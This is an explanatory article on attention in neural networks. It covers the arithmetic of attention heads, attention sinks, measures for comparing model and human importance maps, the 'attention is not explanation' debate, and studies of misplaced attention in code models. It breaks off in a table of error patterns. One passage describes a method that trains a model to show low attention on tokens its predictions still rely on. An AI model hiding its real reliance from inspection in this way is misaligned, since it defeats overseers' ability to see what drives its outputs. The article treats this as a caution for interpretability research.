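# Supervising and correcting where neural networks attend

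## What attention is in a neural network and what it means for it to be misplaced

Attention is an operation that combines information from many parts of a neural network's input, weighting some parts more heavily than others. The network computes new weights for each input. Researchers can read the weights, train the network to distribute them differently, or overwrite them while it runs, mostly in the hope of reducing errors.

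Attention first arose in computer vision as a way to save computation by processing only some regions of an image, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022). Bahdanau and colleagues then built it into a machine translation system, and for some years it remained an addition to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence and introduced the transformer, which consists of attention layers and simple feed-forward layers. Nearly all large language models now use this design.

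*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares code-writing models with human programmers, gives an example of what can go wrong. CodeGen-2.7B, an open model from Salesforce, was asked for a function that matches a string with an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. It wrote one that returns true only if the string contains "ab". The function therefore rejects a lone "a", which should match, as if the request had not included the words "zero or more".

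### How one attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head moves information between these vectors. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant at the token's position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the content the head passes on.

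To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each of these scores by the square root of the key length, d_k. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

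Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The division keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with many entries produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a range where its gradients are so small that the network learns little.

Suppose a head processes the four tokens "zero", "or", "more" and "b", d_k is 4, and the query at "b" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The numbers are invented and the value vectors have only two entries, to keep the arithmetic short.

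| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.534 | (1, 0) |
| or | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.072 | (0, 0) |
| more | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | (0, 1) |
| b | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 13.826, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output at "b" is 0.534 × (1, 0) + 0.072 × (0, 0) + 0.197 × (0, 1) + 0.197 × (1, 1), or about (0.73, 0.39). More than half of the output comes from "zero".

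If "zero" instead has the key (0, 1, 0, 0), its score falls to 0, the weights become 0.134, 0.134, 0.366 and 0.366, and the output moves to (0.50, 0.73). The other three tokens gain the 0.40 that "zero" loses, because the weights always sum to one. In papers, saying that a model "attends to" a word means only that the word's weight is high.

In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights 0. In the example, the last token, "b", can draw on all four tokens, while the first, "zero", can draw only on itself.

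### Heads, layers and image patches

A transformer runs many heads in parallel in each of its stacked layers. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers with eight heads each. Each token's vector had 512 entries, each head used queries, keys and values with 64 entries each, and another learned matrix combined the eight outputs. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions, but much of the computation happens outside it.

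CodeGen-2.7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets of attention weights at every position. To say where the model attends, someone has to choose how to summarize them all. Weights in later layers are also harder to interpret. After the first layer, the vector at "b" already contains information from "zero" and "more", so a weight on that position in layer 20 applies to this combined information, not only to the letter b.

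Attention works the same way on images once they have been turned into a sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, N is 196. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned matrix maps the list to a vector of the model's working size, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model then treats each patch like any other token, but it has no mask, so every patch can draw on every other. An extra token at the front of the sequence gathers information for the final classification. Its weights over the 196 patches form a 14 by 14 grid that can be laid over the image as a heat map. In many vision-language models, which take images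 and text and produce text, patches and words share one sequence, and a head divides its weights among both.

### Two things called attention

"Attention" also has a looser meaning. Kou and colleagues use "model attention" for how important each word of a request was to the generated code, however that importance is calculated, and they liken it to what other researchers call saliency maps or feature attribution. A neutral term for any such set of scores, one for each word or image region, is an importance map. Researchers can compute the map from attention weights, from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input, or from perturbation, which means deleting or replacing a part and observing how the output changes.

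Gradient and perturbation methods do not require attention layers. They also work on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, and researchers still refer to the "attention" of such networks. Some convolutional networks also contain actual attention modules, as Brauwers and Frasincar describe, so the type of network is not enough to tell which meaning an author intends.

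The evidence in the coding example is a perturbation map. Kou and colleagues masked each word of the request in turn, let an older language model called BERT fill in a substitute, had CodeGen write the program again and compared the two programs. The words whose replacement changed the program most were all outside the phrase "followed by zero or more", which nearly restates the error. The map does not show how much weight the 1,024 heads put on the phrase.

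An argument over whether attention weights make a good importance map began in 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates the second finding with a model that is given the sentence "John travelled to the garden" and asked where John went. Deliberately shifting weight to an irrelevant word hardly changed the model's output. The same thing would happen in the four-token example if all four tokens had the same value vector, because every set of weights would then produce the same output.

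Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The 2019 figures therefore do not carry over to transformers with hundreds of heads. The same caution still applies to transformers, because an attention weight does not reflect what the value contains or what later layers do with it.

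### When attention is misplaced

Some part of the input usually contains what the model needs to produce the right output. We call this part the evidence region. In the coding request, it is the phrase "zero or more"; in a photograph, it might be the patches that show the animal. Attention is misplaced when an importance map gives the evidence region less weight than it should have according to a stated reference.

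An attention weight can only be judged too low or too high against a reference. In the second version of the four-token example, "zero" has a weight of 0.134. That is too little compared with an equal share of 0.25 per token, and far too little compared with the 0.534 of the first version, but more than enough compared with a target map that assigns "zero" a weight of 0.10.

A reference can come from another model, from the same model's successful runs, or from people. Researchers record human attention in several ways. An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. In click studies, people click on a blurred image to uncover the regions they want to see. Annotators may also mark the words that matter, as programmers did for the coding requests. Marked words reflect considered judgement, whereas gaze also includes glances at things that turned out to be useless. People also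 don't agree perfectly. The two programmers who marked the requests reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Two studies of language models show how much the choice of evidence region matters. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, asked Llama-2 models factual questions, such as the birth year of a named basketball player, and found that wrong answers went with less attention to the name, which they call a constraint on the answer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, use "constraints" to mean requirements of method, length, style, keywords and structure. They took problems that a model had already solved, extracted such requirements from its own correct solution, and added them to the prompt. Performance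 dropped even though the model had met every requirement before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall in their tests, solved only 85.0% of the multi-hop questions that it had previously answered correctly. The link with attention was the reverse of that in the first study, as models tended to put a larger share of attention on the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded.

The two findings are compatible because the player's name is needed for the answer, while the added requirements are not needed to solve the problem. Since attention weights sum to one, extra weight on the requirements leaves less for everything else, including the problem statement. A rule that more attention to "constraints" is better would therefore fit the first study but not the second.

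### Three questions that need separate answers

Three questions matter in practice. Is misplaced attention associated with wrong outputs? Can training remove it, and do the outputs improve when it does? Can a user correct it for a single prompt without training?

In the coding example, answering the question about errors requires counting failures over many requests to see whether programs fail more often when the condition in the request scores low. Attention supervision addresses the question about training. It adds a term to the training loss that pulls the model's importance map toward a target map, such as the words that programmers marked. Attention steering addresses the question about users. The user highlights "zero or more", and software raises the attention weights on that span while the trained model runs, without changing the model's parameters.

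*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a basis for separating these questions. It uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, which has association (whether A correlates with B) on the lowest rung and intervention (whether changing A changes B) above it. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one, since a third factor may be driving both A and B. The question about errors is one of association. Training and steering are both interventions, but training changes the parameters for all future inputs, while steering changes the attention weights in a single run.

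In the Llama-2 study, a player's fame could be such a third factor, producing both the high attention and the correct answer. The attention weights on a player's name also predicted how well known the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three model sizes, and the models answered better about well-known players. If fame does explain both, forcing more attention onto an obscure player's name will not supply a birth year that the model never learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left the manipulation of attention to future work, so their result shows only that attention predicts errors.

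Errors also occur where attention looks fine. When CodeGen-2.7B was asked for the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics, it wrote a program for the factorial, even though "bell" had one of the highest attention scores in the request. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word and reports that the balance of attention between the forbidden word and the negation did not distinguish failures from successes. In the late layers, attention pushed against the forbidden word while the feed-forward networks promoted it, and in failures the feed-forward push was larger.

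The question about training can also have a different answer from the other two. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a 2020 method that trains a model to put little attention weight on forbidden tokens while its predictions still demonstrably rely on them. If training can hide reliance in this way, it can presumably also make an attention map match its target without much changing the computation behind the output. In that case, a better-looking map doesn't prove that the model is better. Outputs could also, in principle, improve after attention supervision only because of the additional training, regardless of what the target map contains.

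Steering attention can work even when attention weights explain little about a prediction. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) reweighted selected heads toward highlighted spans, which greatly improved instruction following in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, both small and old by present standards. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace, who showed that some very different weights leave a prediction unchanged, because steering needs only some other weights that change it. The original weights also need not have caused the error. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that an instruction fails when competing content in the prompt dominates the update, and that extra attention raises the instruction's influence relative to that content. Such a boost could outweigh a fault elsewhere in the network.

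The reverse inference also fails. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a simple classifier identifies a concept from a model's internal activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also warn against generalising from a single repair. If raising the weights on "zero or more" yields a correct program, the user has learned something about that request, but would need further tests to know whether the same change would help with the next one.

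## Measuring where a model attends

To claim that a model attends too little to part of its input, a researcher has to choose an importance map, a reference and a way to compare the two. Each choice can change the conclusion, even for the same model and prompt.

### Choosing the signal

Attention weights require the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Reading them requires access to the model's internals and an implementation of attention that stores the full table of weights, which fast implementations never do. The table is also large. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of CodeGen-2.7B compute about a billion weights, and the mask sets nearly half of them to zero.

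Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming v2*, reduced the table of attention weights by reading only those at the last token of the prompt, where their vision-language models predict the first token of an answer. They averaged the weights across heads within each layer but kept the layers separate. The models come from the Qwen3.5 family, in which only every fourth layer computes ordinary attention weights. The other layers use linear attention, which takes less compute but doesn't produce these weights, so the analysis covers eight layers.

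Averaging treats all heads alike, although they have different functions. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites an analysis by Vig and Belinkov in which attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers, and no single head captured several relations. Averaging over all heads and layers can therefore hide the few heads that matter for a given question.

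Attention rollout addresses the mixing of information between layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula, in which A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights in layer l and I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token's vector that bypasses the attention layer:

rollout = product over all layers of (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

Suppose "b" attends to "more" with a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and "more" attends to "zero" with a weight of 0.6 in the first. Halving these weights gives 0.25 and 0.30, so this path adds 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 to the importance of "zero" for "b". Rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks. Relevance propagation, which the same paper describes, distributes the output score backward through the whole model, including the feed-forward networks, and keeps the total constant at each layer.

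Computing gradients also requires the model's parameters and a backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust those parameters. Some methods combine gradients with attention. Grad-SAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and multiplies each weight by its gradient. A large weight then counts only if raising it slightly would raise the output score.

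Perturbation needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a closed model, such as a commercial system that customers can only query. Its drawback is the number of runs it needs. Deleting each word of a 200-word prompt in turn takes 200 runs, plus one for the original. If the system samples its answers at random, each deletion needs several runs to separate its effect from chance. Scoring whole sentences instead of words takes fewer runs, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a sentence-level method for closed models.

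None of these signals is standard. Kou and colleagues calculated their code models' attention in twelve ways, and researchers who study vision-language models often read only selected layers.

### Attention sinks

The brightest token in a heat map of raw attention weights often has no content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that attracts very high weight although it carries little information. The survey reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently has the largest weight in 98% of heads.

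Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to make long-running text generation more efficient, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). They kept only a sliding window of recent tokens in memory. The model's prediction error rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens fell out of the window, and keeping just four initial tokens in memory fixed the problem.

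A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token is relevant to the query, so the head puts the surplus weight on the sink, which serves as a null position. Another view is that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a null position.

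Sinks also occur beyond the first token, so dropping that token from an attention map does not remove them all. In BERT they include the markers that separate sentences, and in vision models they include background patches. A vision-language model can have sinks in both its text and its image. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 depend on the token's identity rather than its position, with language tags and punctuation drawing high weight. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found further sinks that arise mostly in the middle layers, draw less weight than the first token and sometimes disappear after a few layers.

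Su and colleagues classify a token as a sink if the total weight it receives from all positions exceeds τ times the average total over all tokens, where τ is a large number such as 1,000. This rule needs adapting for short inputs. The weights at each position sum to 1, so the average total is exactly 1, and no token in an input of L tokens can receive more than L. With τ at 1,000, no token in an image of 196 patches can qualify as a sink.

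Sinks distort raw maps because their size varies. Suppose that in one prompt the sink gets 0.80 of the weight, the evidence region 0.10 and all other words 0.10, while in another prompt the shares are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The evidence region's raw share doubles, but its share of the weight on content tokens is one half in both prompts. The usual remedy is to remove the sinks from the map and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. But the head may have drawn less from the content tokens in the first prompt, and rescaling removes that difference, so it makes sense to report both the raw and rescaled shares.

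Sink tokens should be filtered out of the attention map rather than removed from the prompt, because removing the start token while a model runs can substantially degrade models that have learned to rely on it (*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). The same paper cites evidence that sinks concentrate in specialised heads, so another option is to leave those heads out of the average. Wei and colleagues rescaled their attention weights within the image tokens, which excludes sinks in the text but not those on background patches.

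### Comparing two maps

Five measures are commonly used to compare a model's map with a reference, each giving a single number. A small invented example shows how they differ. An image has six patches, and patches 1 and 2 are the evidence region. The target map comes from people, and maps A and B come from two models.

| Map | Weights on patches 1 to 6 | Rank correlation | Top-2 IoU | AUROC | Share on evidence | KL divergence |
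|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| A | 0.20, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.45, 0.35, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Rank correlation compares only the order of the patches. Map A is almost uniform but scores a perfect 1 because it ranks the patches in the same order as the target. Map B puts most of its weight on the evidence, but its score drops to 0.43 because it reverses the order of the four patches outside the evidence. Kendall's τ, another rank measure, is the number of pairs of patches that the two maps put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For map B it is (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20.

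The share of weight on the evidence region reverses the ranking, with 0.80 for B and 0.38 for A. The KL divergence also reverses it. It sums t × ln(t/m) over all patches, where t is the target weight and m is the model's weight, and lower is better. The sum becomes infinite if the model puts zero weight on a patch that has weight in the target. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each map with the average of the two, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

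The remaining two measures can't separate A from B. Top-k overlap compares the k patches with the highest weights to the evidence region, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch inside the region has a higher weight than a randomly chosen patch outside it, with 0.5 as the chance level.

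The right measure depends on the reference. If annotators only marked a region, the reference doesn't rank the patches outside it, so a measure that scores their order adds noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness in their use of Kendall's τ on long texts, where the ranking includes many irrelevant words. A rank measure also doesn't capture the amount of attention weight, which matters when the concern is how much information reaches the output.

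Raw shares of attention can be very small. *Semantic Gravity Wells* averaged attention over heads and layers at the point where a model either writes or avoids a forbidden word. When the model failed to avoid the word, the question received 0.211 of the weight, the forbidden word 0.011 and the words "Do not" 0.006. More than three quarters of the weight lay elsewhere, probably much of it on attention sinks.

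### A floor and a ceiling

A score of 0.26 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial map would score and how well people agree with one another. The classic illustration is a study of visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed about 800 online workers blurred images, each with a question, and asked them to sharpen the regions they needed by rubbing over them with the mouse.

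Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task, in which workers sharpened the parts of a blurred image needed to answer a question. They then tested each version by asking new people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. The best version showed workers the blurred image and the answer. Its images let the new people answer 78.7% of the questions correctly, against 80.0% with the full original. When workers did not see the answer, accuracy was 75.2%. These workers often stopped too early; asked how many players were visible, someone might uncover two, answer "two" and miss a third. When workers saw both the answer and the sharp original, accuracy was 71.2%. These workers had to imagine what another person would need to see.

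Das and colleagues collected maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of image and question. They scaled all maps to a grid of 14 by 14 and computed rank correlations, because changing how peaked a map is does not affect its ranks. On the validation pairs, where three people had worked on each, the results were:

| Map compared with human maps | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 |
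| Attention of the tested models | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Fixed map that marks the centre | 0.458 |
| Saliency model trained on free viewing | 0.497 |
| Another person | 0.623 |

The models scored well above random but below a centre map that is the same for every image. On a scale where the centre map scores 0 and agreement between people scores 1, the best model scores about −1.2. Much of the score of the saliency model, which predicts where people look without any task, also comes from centre bias, as its maps correlated at 0.877 with the centre map. Das and colleagues suggest that this bias arises because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and salient objects in the middle are likely subjects for a question.

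To control for the bias, they removed all human maps that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining maps, the models scored between 0.04 and 0.11 and the saliency model scored −0.06. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this filter creates survivorship bias because it keeps only an unusual subset of images. They also cite evidence that mouse data are noisy and agree poorly with real eye fixations. They recommend keeping all the images and using measures that resist centre bias. One is shuffled AUC, which contrasts the points people fixated in an image with points fixated in other images, so a map that only marks the centre has no advantage. Another is information gain, which measures how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline such as the centre map.

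The ceiling of 0.623 is hard to interpret because two people's maps can differ without either being wrong. If the question is what animal is in the picture, a map that marks the cat is enough to answer it, and so is any larger map that includes the cat. Das and colleagues point out that even the smallest necessary region is hard to define, because people can often still answer after random pixels have been blacked out. The models in the study are long obsolete, but the centre map remains a useful floor for any comparison with human gaze or clicks.

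A recent example is top-k IoU, which Wei and colleagues computed on 405 questions from TreeBench, a benchmark that comes with boxes around the visual evidence. They select the k image tokens with the highest attention weight, where k is the number of image tokens the boxes cover. Because the selected set and the boxed set are the same size, the IoU equals p / (2 − p), where p is the fraction of selected tokens that lie in the boxes.

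The scores are between 10.0% and 11.9% in all eight layers, for models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, before and after training on questions that require evidence from several regions. At an IoU of 11%, about one in five selected tokens falls inside the boxes. A random selection would do equally well if the boxes covered a fifth of the image, and worse if they covered less, so the score is hard to judge without knowing how large the boxes are.

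Training raised the IoU in seven of the eight layers of the smaller model and six of the eight in the larger one, by at most 0.53 percentage points. During the same training, the larger model's accuracy on TreeBench rose from 46.67% to 51.60%. Wei and colleagues caution that their metric measures spatial alignment at the last position of the prompt, not total attention or the correctness of answers. The IoU gains are so small that they give little reason to attribute the higher accuracy to attention.

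### Does the map reflect what the model uses?

A map may closely match a reference yet reveal little about how the model reached its output. The 2019 dispute was about this problem, and its tests are still useful. Jain and Wallace, who worked mainly with recurrent networks, first compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. On IMDb film reviews, the average Kendall's τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, it was close to 0.1 for both.

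The correlations with gradients were much higher, between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks, when a simpler network processed each word on its own before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the recurrent network lowered the correlations by blending information from the whole text into each word's vector. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this suspicion. It found that attention follows the importance of the blended vectors more closely than the importance of the input words. Transformers also blend information across words, starting in the first layer.

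Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models directly. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while the weights found by the search emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, because a few words are decisive there and moving weight away from them changed the positive predictions.

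Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion from the altered weights. The search had treated the weights of each text as free numbers, detached from the network that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. An explanation also need not be the only possible one. They proposed four tests:

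- **Uniform weights.** Train the same model with equal weights on all words. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention was hardly needed there, so the dataset cannot settle the dispute. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** Train the model eight times from different starting values and see how much the weights vary anyway. For records without diabetes they varied considerably, which makes the altered weights for those records less striking.
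- **Frozen weights in a simpler model.** Give the trained attention weights to a network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with uniform weights.
- **A trained adversary.** Train a second model to imitate the predictions of the first while its attention weights move as far away as possible.

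The adversary's results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb it kept an F1 score of 0.906 while its weights differed from the originals by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. However, when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave adversarial weights to the simpler network, it scored 0.700 on IMDb, against 0.905 with the original weights. The anemia records were an exception, and adversarial weights worked as well there as the originals. Trained attention had thus usually captured something about the importance of words that the adversarial weights did not.

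Later work also found limits in the adversary test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that we cannot tell whether a divergent map is deceptive or another valid explanation unless we know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce divergent weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

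The two sides disagreed partly about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the model produced its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that neither side's results rule out using attention for plausible explanations, but that the adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation.

More recent studies of transformers tend to examine which heads carry useful information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which learns one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts how deleting tokens affects the generated text. It learns the coefficients by deleting random sets of tokens from training examples and measuring the effects. For a new text, it needs only the attention weights and these coefficients. AT2 was about as reliable as methods that repeat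 the deletions for every example, and several times more efficient. In the same tests, simply averaging attention over layers and heads could be quite inaccurate.

This result suggests that attention weights in a transformer do contain information about what the output depends on, but researchers need interventions to learn which heads to trust. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using attention features to predict the effect of removing an image region. It argues that the weights control how much of a region can enter the text representation, but presents part of this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

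### The deletion test

The deletion test checks whether a map is faithful without relying on human judgement. It ranks the words or patches by the map, removes the highest-ranked ones and runs the model again. If the map is faithful, this should lower the probability of the original output much more than removing the same number at random. For example, removing the three top-ranked words might lower an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while removing three random words lowers it only to 0.80. The reverse test removes the lowest-ranked parts, which should barely change the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* used AT2 to prune unimportant context from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and the answers improved.

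Wei and colleagues used deletion to check training questions that should require several image regions. They covered one region at a time with a grey block and asked a model the question again. If the model still gave the reference answer, or gave an unusable response, they asked twice more. They counted the region as redundant if at least two of the three responses matched the reference answer. They rejected a question only if it had two or more redundant regions, because single responses vary and parts of a covered region could remain visible at the edge of a neighbouring crop.

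Any redundant input can mislead the test. If a prompt states a fact twice, deleting either statement may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model uses both. Removing words also breaks sentences, and covering parts of an image with grey blocks produces images unlike those in training, so the output may change only because the input is unusual. Substituting a plausible word, as Kou and colleagues did with BERT, reduces this risk but may change the meaning.

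A faithful map need not resemble a human one, particularly when the model's output is wrong. CodeGen's faulty program ignored "zero or more", so a faithful map should give that phrase a low score. A map that highlighted the phrase would match the programmers' attention more closely but describe the model less accurately.

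## Whether misplaced attention accompanies errors in language and code models

Testing whether misplaced attention accompanies errors requires comparing how often attention is misplaced when the model is wrong with how often it is misplaced when the model is right. A single wrong answer with misplaced attention proves little, because the two rates may be equal.

An invented example shows the calculation. A model answers 200 questions and gets 60 of them wrong. Before checking which ones, a researcher decides that attention counts as misplaced if the evidence region gets less than 10% of the weight on content words. The counts are:

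| | Wrong answers | Right answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention misplaced | 36 | 56 | 92 |
| Attention not misplaced | 24 | 84 | 108 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Attention is misplaced in 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, so misplaced attention is associated with errors. Someone who checks only the 92 answers with misplaced attention finds 36 errors, or 39% of those checked, compared with 30% in a random sample. This is a modest improvement, and it misses the other 24 errors. The 20-point difference is also uncertain because there are so few answers. Its 95% interval is roughly 5 to 35 points.

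If attention had instead been misplaced in 84 of the right answers, also 60%, the flag would still cover 36 of the 60 errors, but only 36 of the 120 flagged answers would be wrong. That is 30%, the same as in a random sample, so the flag would be useless for finding errors. A researcher who had looked only at the wrong answers could not tell the two cases apart.

### Wrong programs and the words that programmers marked

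The "zero or more" example comes from Kou and colleagues, who counted such cases in real programs. For reference data, they used 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with tests. Two programmers spent 192 person-hours marking the words they considered important for solving each task, looking for data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "first" or "all". In HumanEval, they marked about 13 of the 93 words in an average description. A third programmer later labelled the 164 HumanEval tasks independently, and agreement among all three was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people.

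The study covered six models: CodeGen, InCoder, PolyCoder, CodeParrot, GPT-J and GPT-4. It computed importance maps in twelve ways. Six summed attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the task or while it wrote the code. Four used gradients, and two used perturbation, namely the BERT masking described earlier and SHAP, which deletes words in many combinations to estimate each word's contribution.

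Kou and colleagues took the 5, 10 or 20 words with the highest scores and compared them with the marked words. They used a version of the F1 score and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. These are the results for five of the twelve measures, averaged over all models except GPT-4:

| Measure | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 5 | Alpha, top 10 | Alpha, top 20 |
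|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Input × gradient, while writing | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Attention weights, all layers, while writing | 33.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Attention weights, all layers, while reading | 24.4% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

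Kou and colleagues conclude that BERT masking agrees best with programmers, and it has the highest F1 throughout. But on alpha, a gradient measure overtakes it at ten words, and at twenty words BERT masking has the lowest of all twelve scores. The bottom two rows come from the same kind of attention weights, but at five words one has an alpha of 0.12 and the other is exactly at chance level.

The ranking also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (2023), covered five models and only the HumanEval tasks, and measured the share of marked words that appeared among the top-scoring ones. SHAP ranked first in that version. CodeGen's top ten words by SHAP covered 26.8% of the marked words, while its top ten by last-layer attention weights while writing code covered 2.5%. In the later version, SHAP fell behind all four gradient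 measures for both the top five and top ten words. The measured agreement between code models and programmers therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

Kou and colleagues also asked 22 computer science students to rate three kinds of map for programs that CodeGen had written. On a seven-point scale, SHAP scored 5.13 for matching the students' own attention, compared with 4.59 for a gradient measure and 3.62 for attention weights. The students also thought SHAP best explained the model's successes and failures. These ratings measure plausibility, since the students could not see what the model had used. Fourteen of the students still didn't trust the model after seeing the maps.

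To find out whether attention explains errors, two of the researchers examined 211 wrong programs, drawn at random from the 920 that CodeGen and GPT-4 had produced. They first worked out what was wrong with each program, sometimes by running it in a debugger, and then checked whether the BERT-masking map could account for the error. In 57 programs (27%) it fitted one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Programs |
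|---|---|
| Little attention to a condition | 6 |
| Little attention to a word describing an operation or object | 13 |
| Little attention to the operation itself | 6 |
| Little attention to a data type | 7 |
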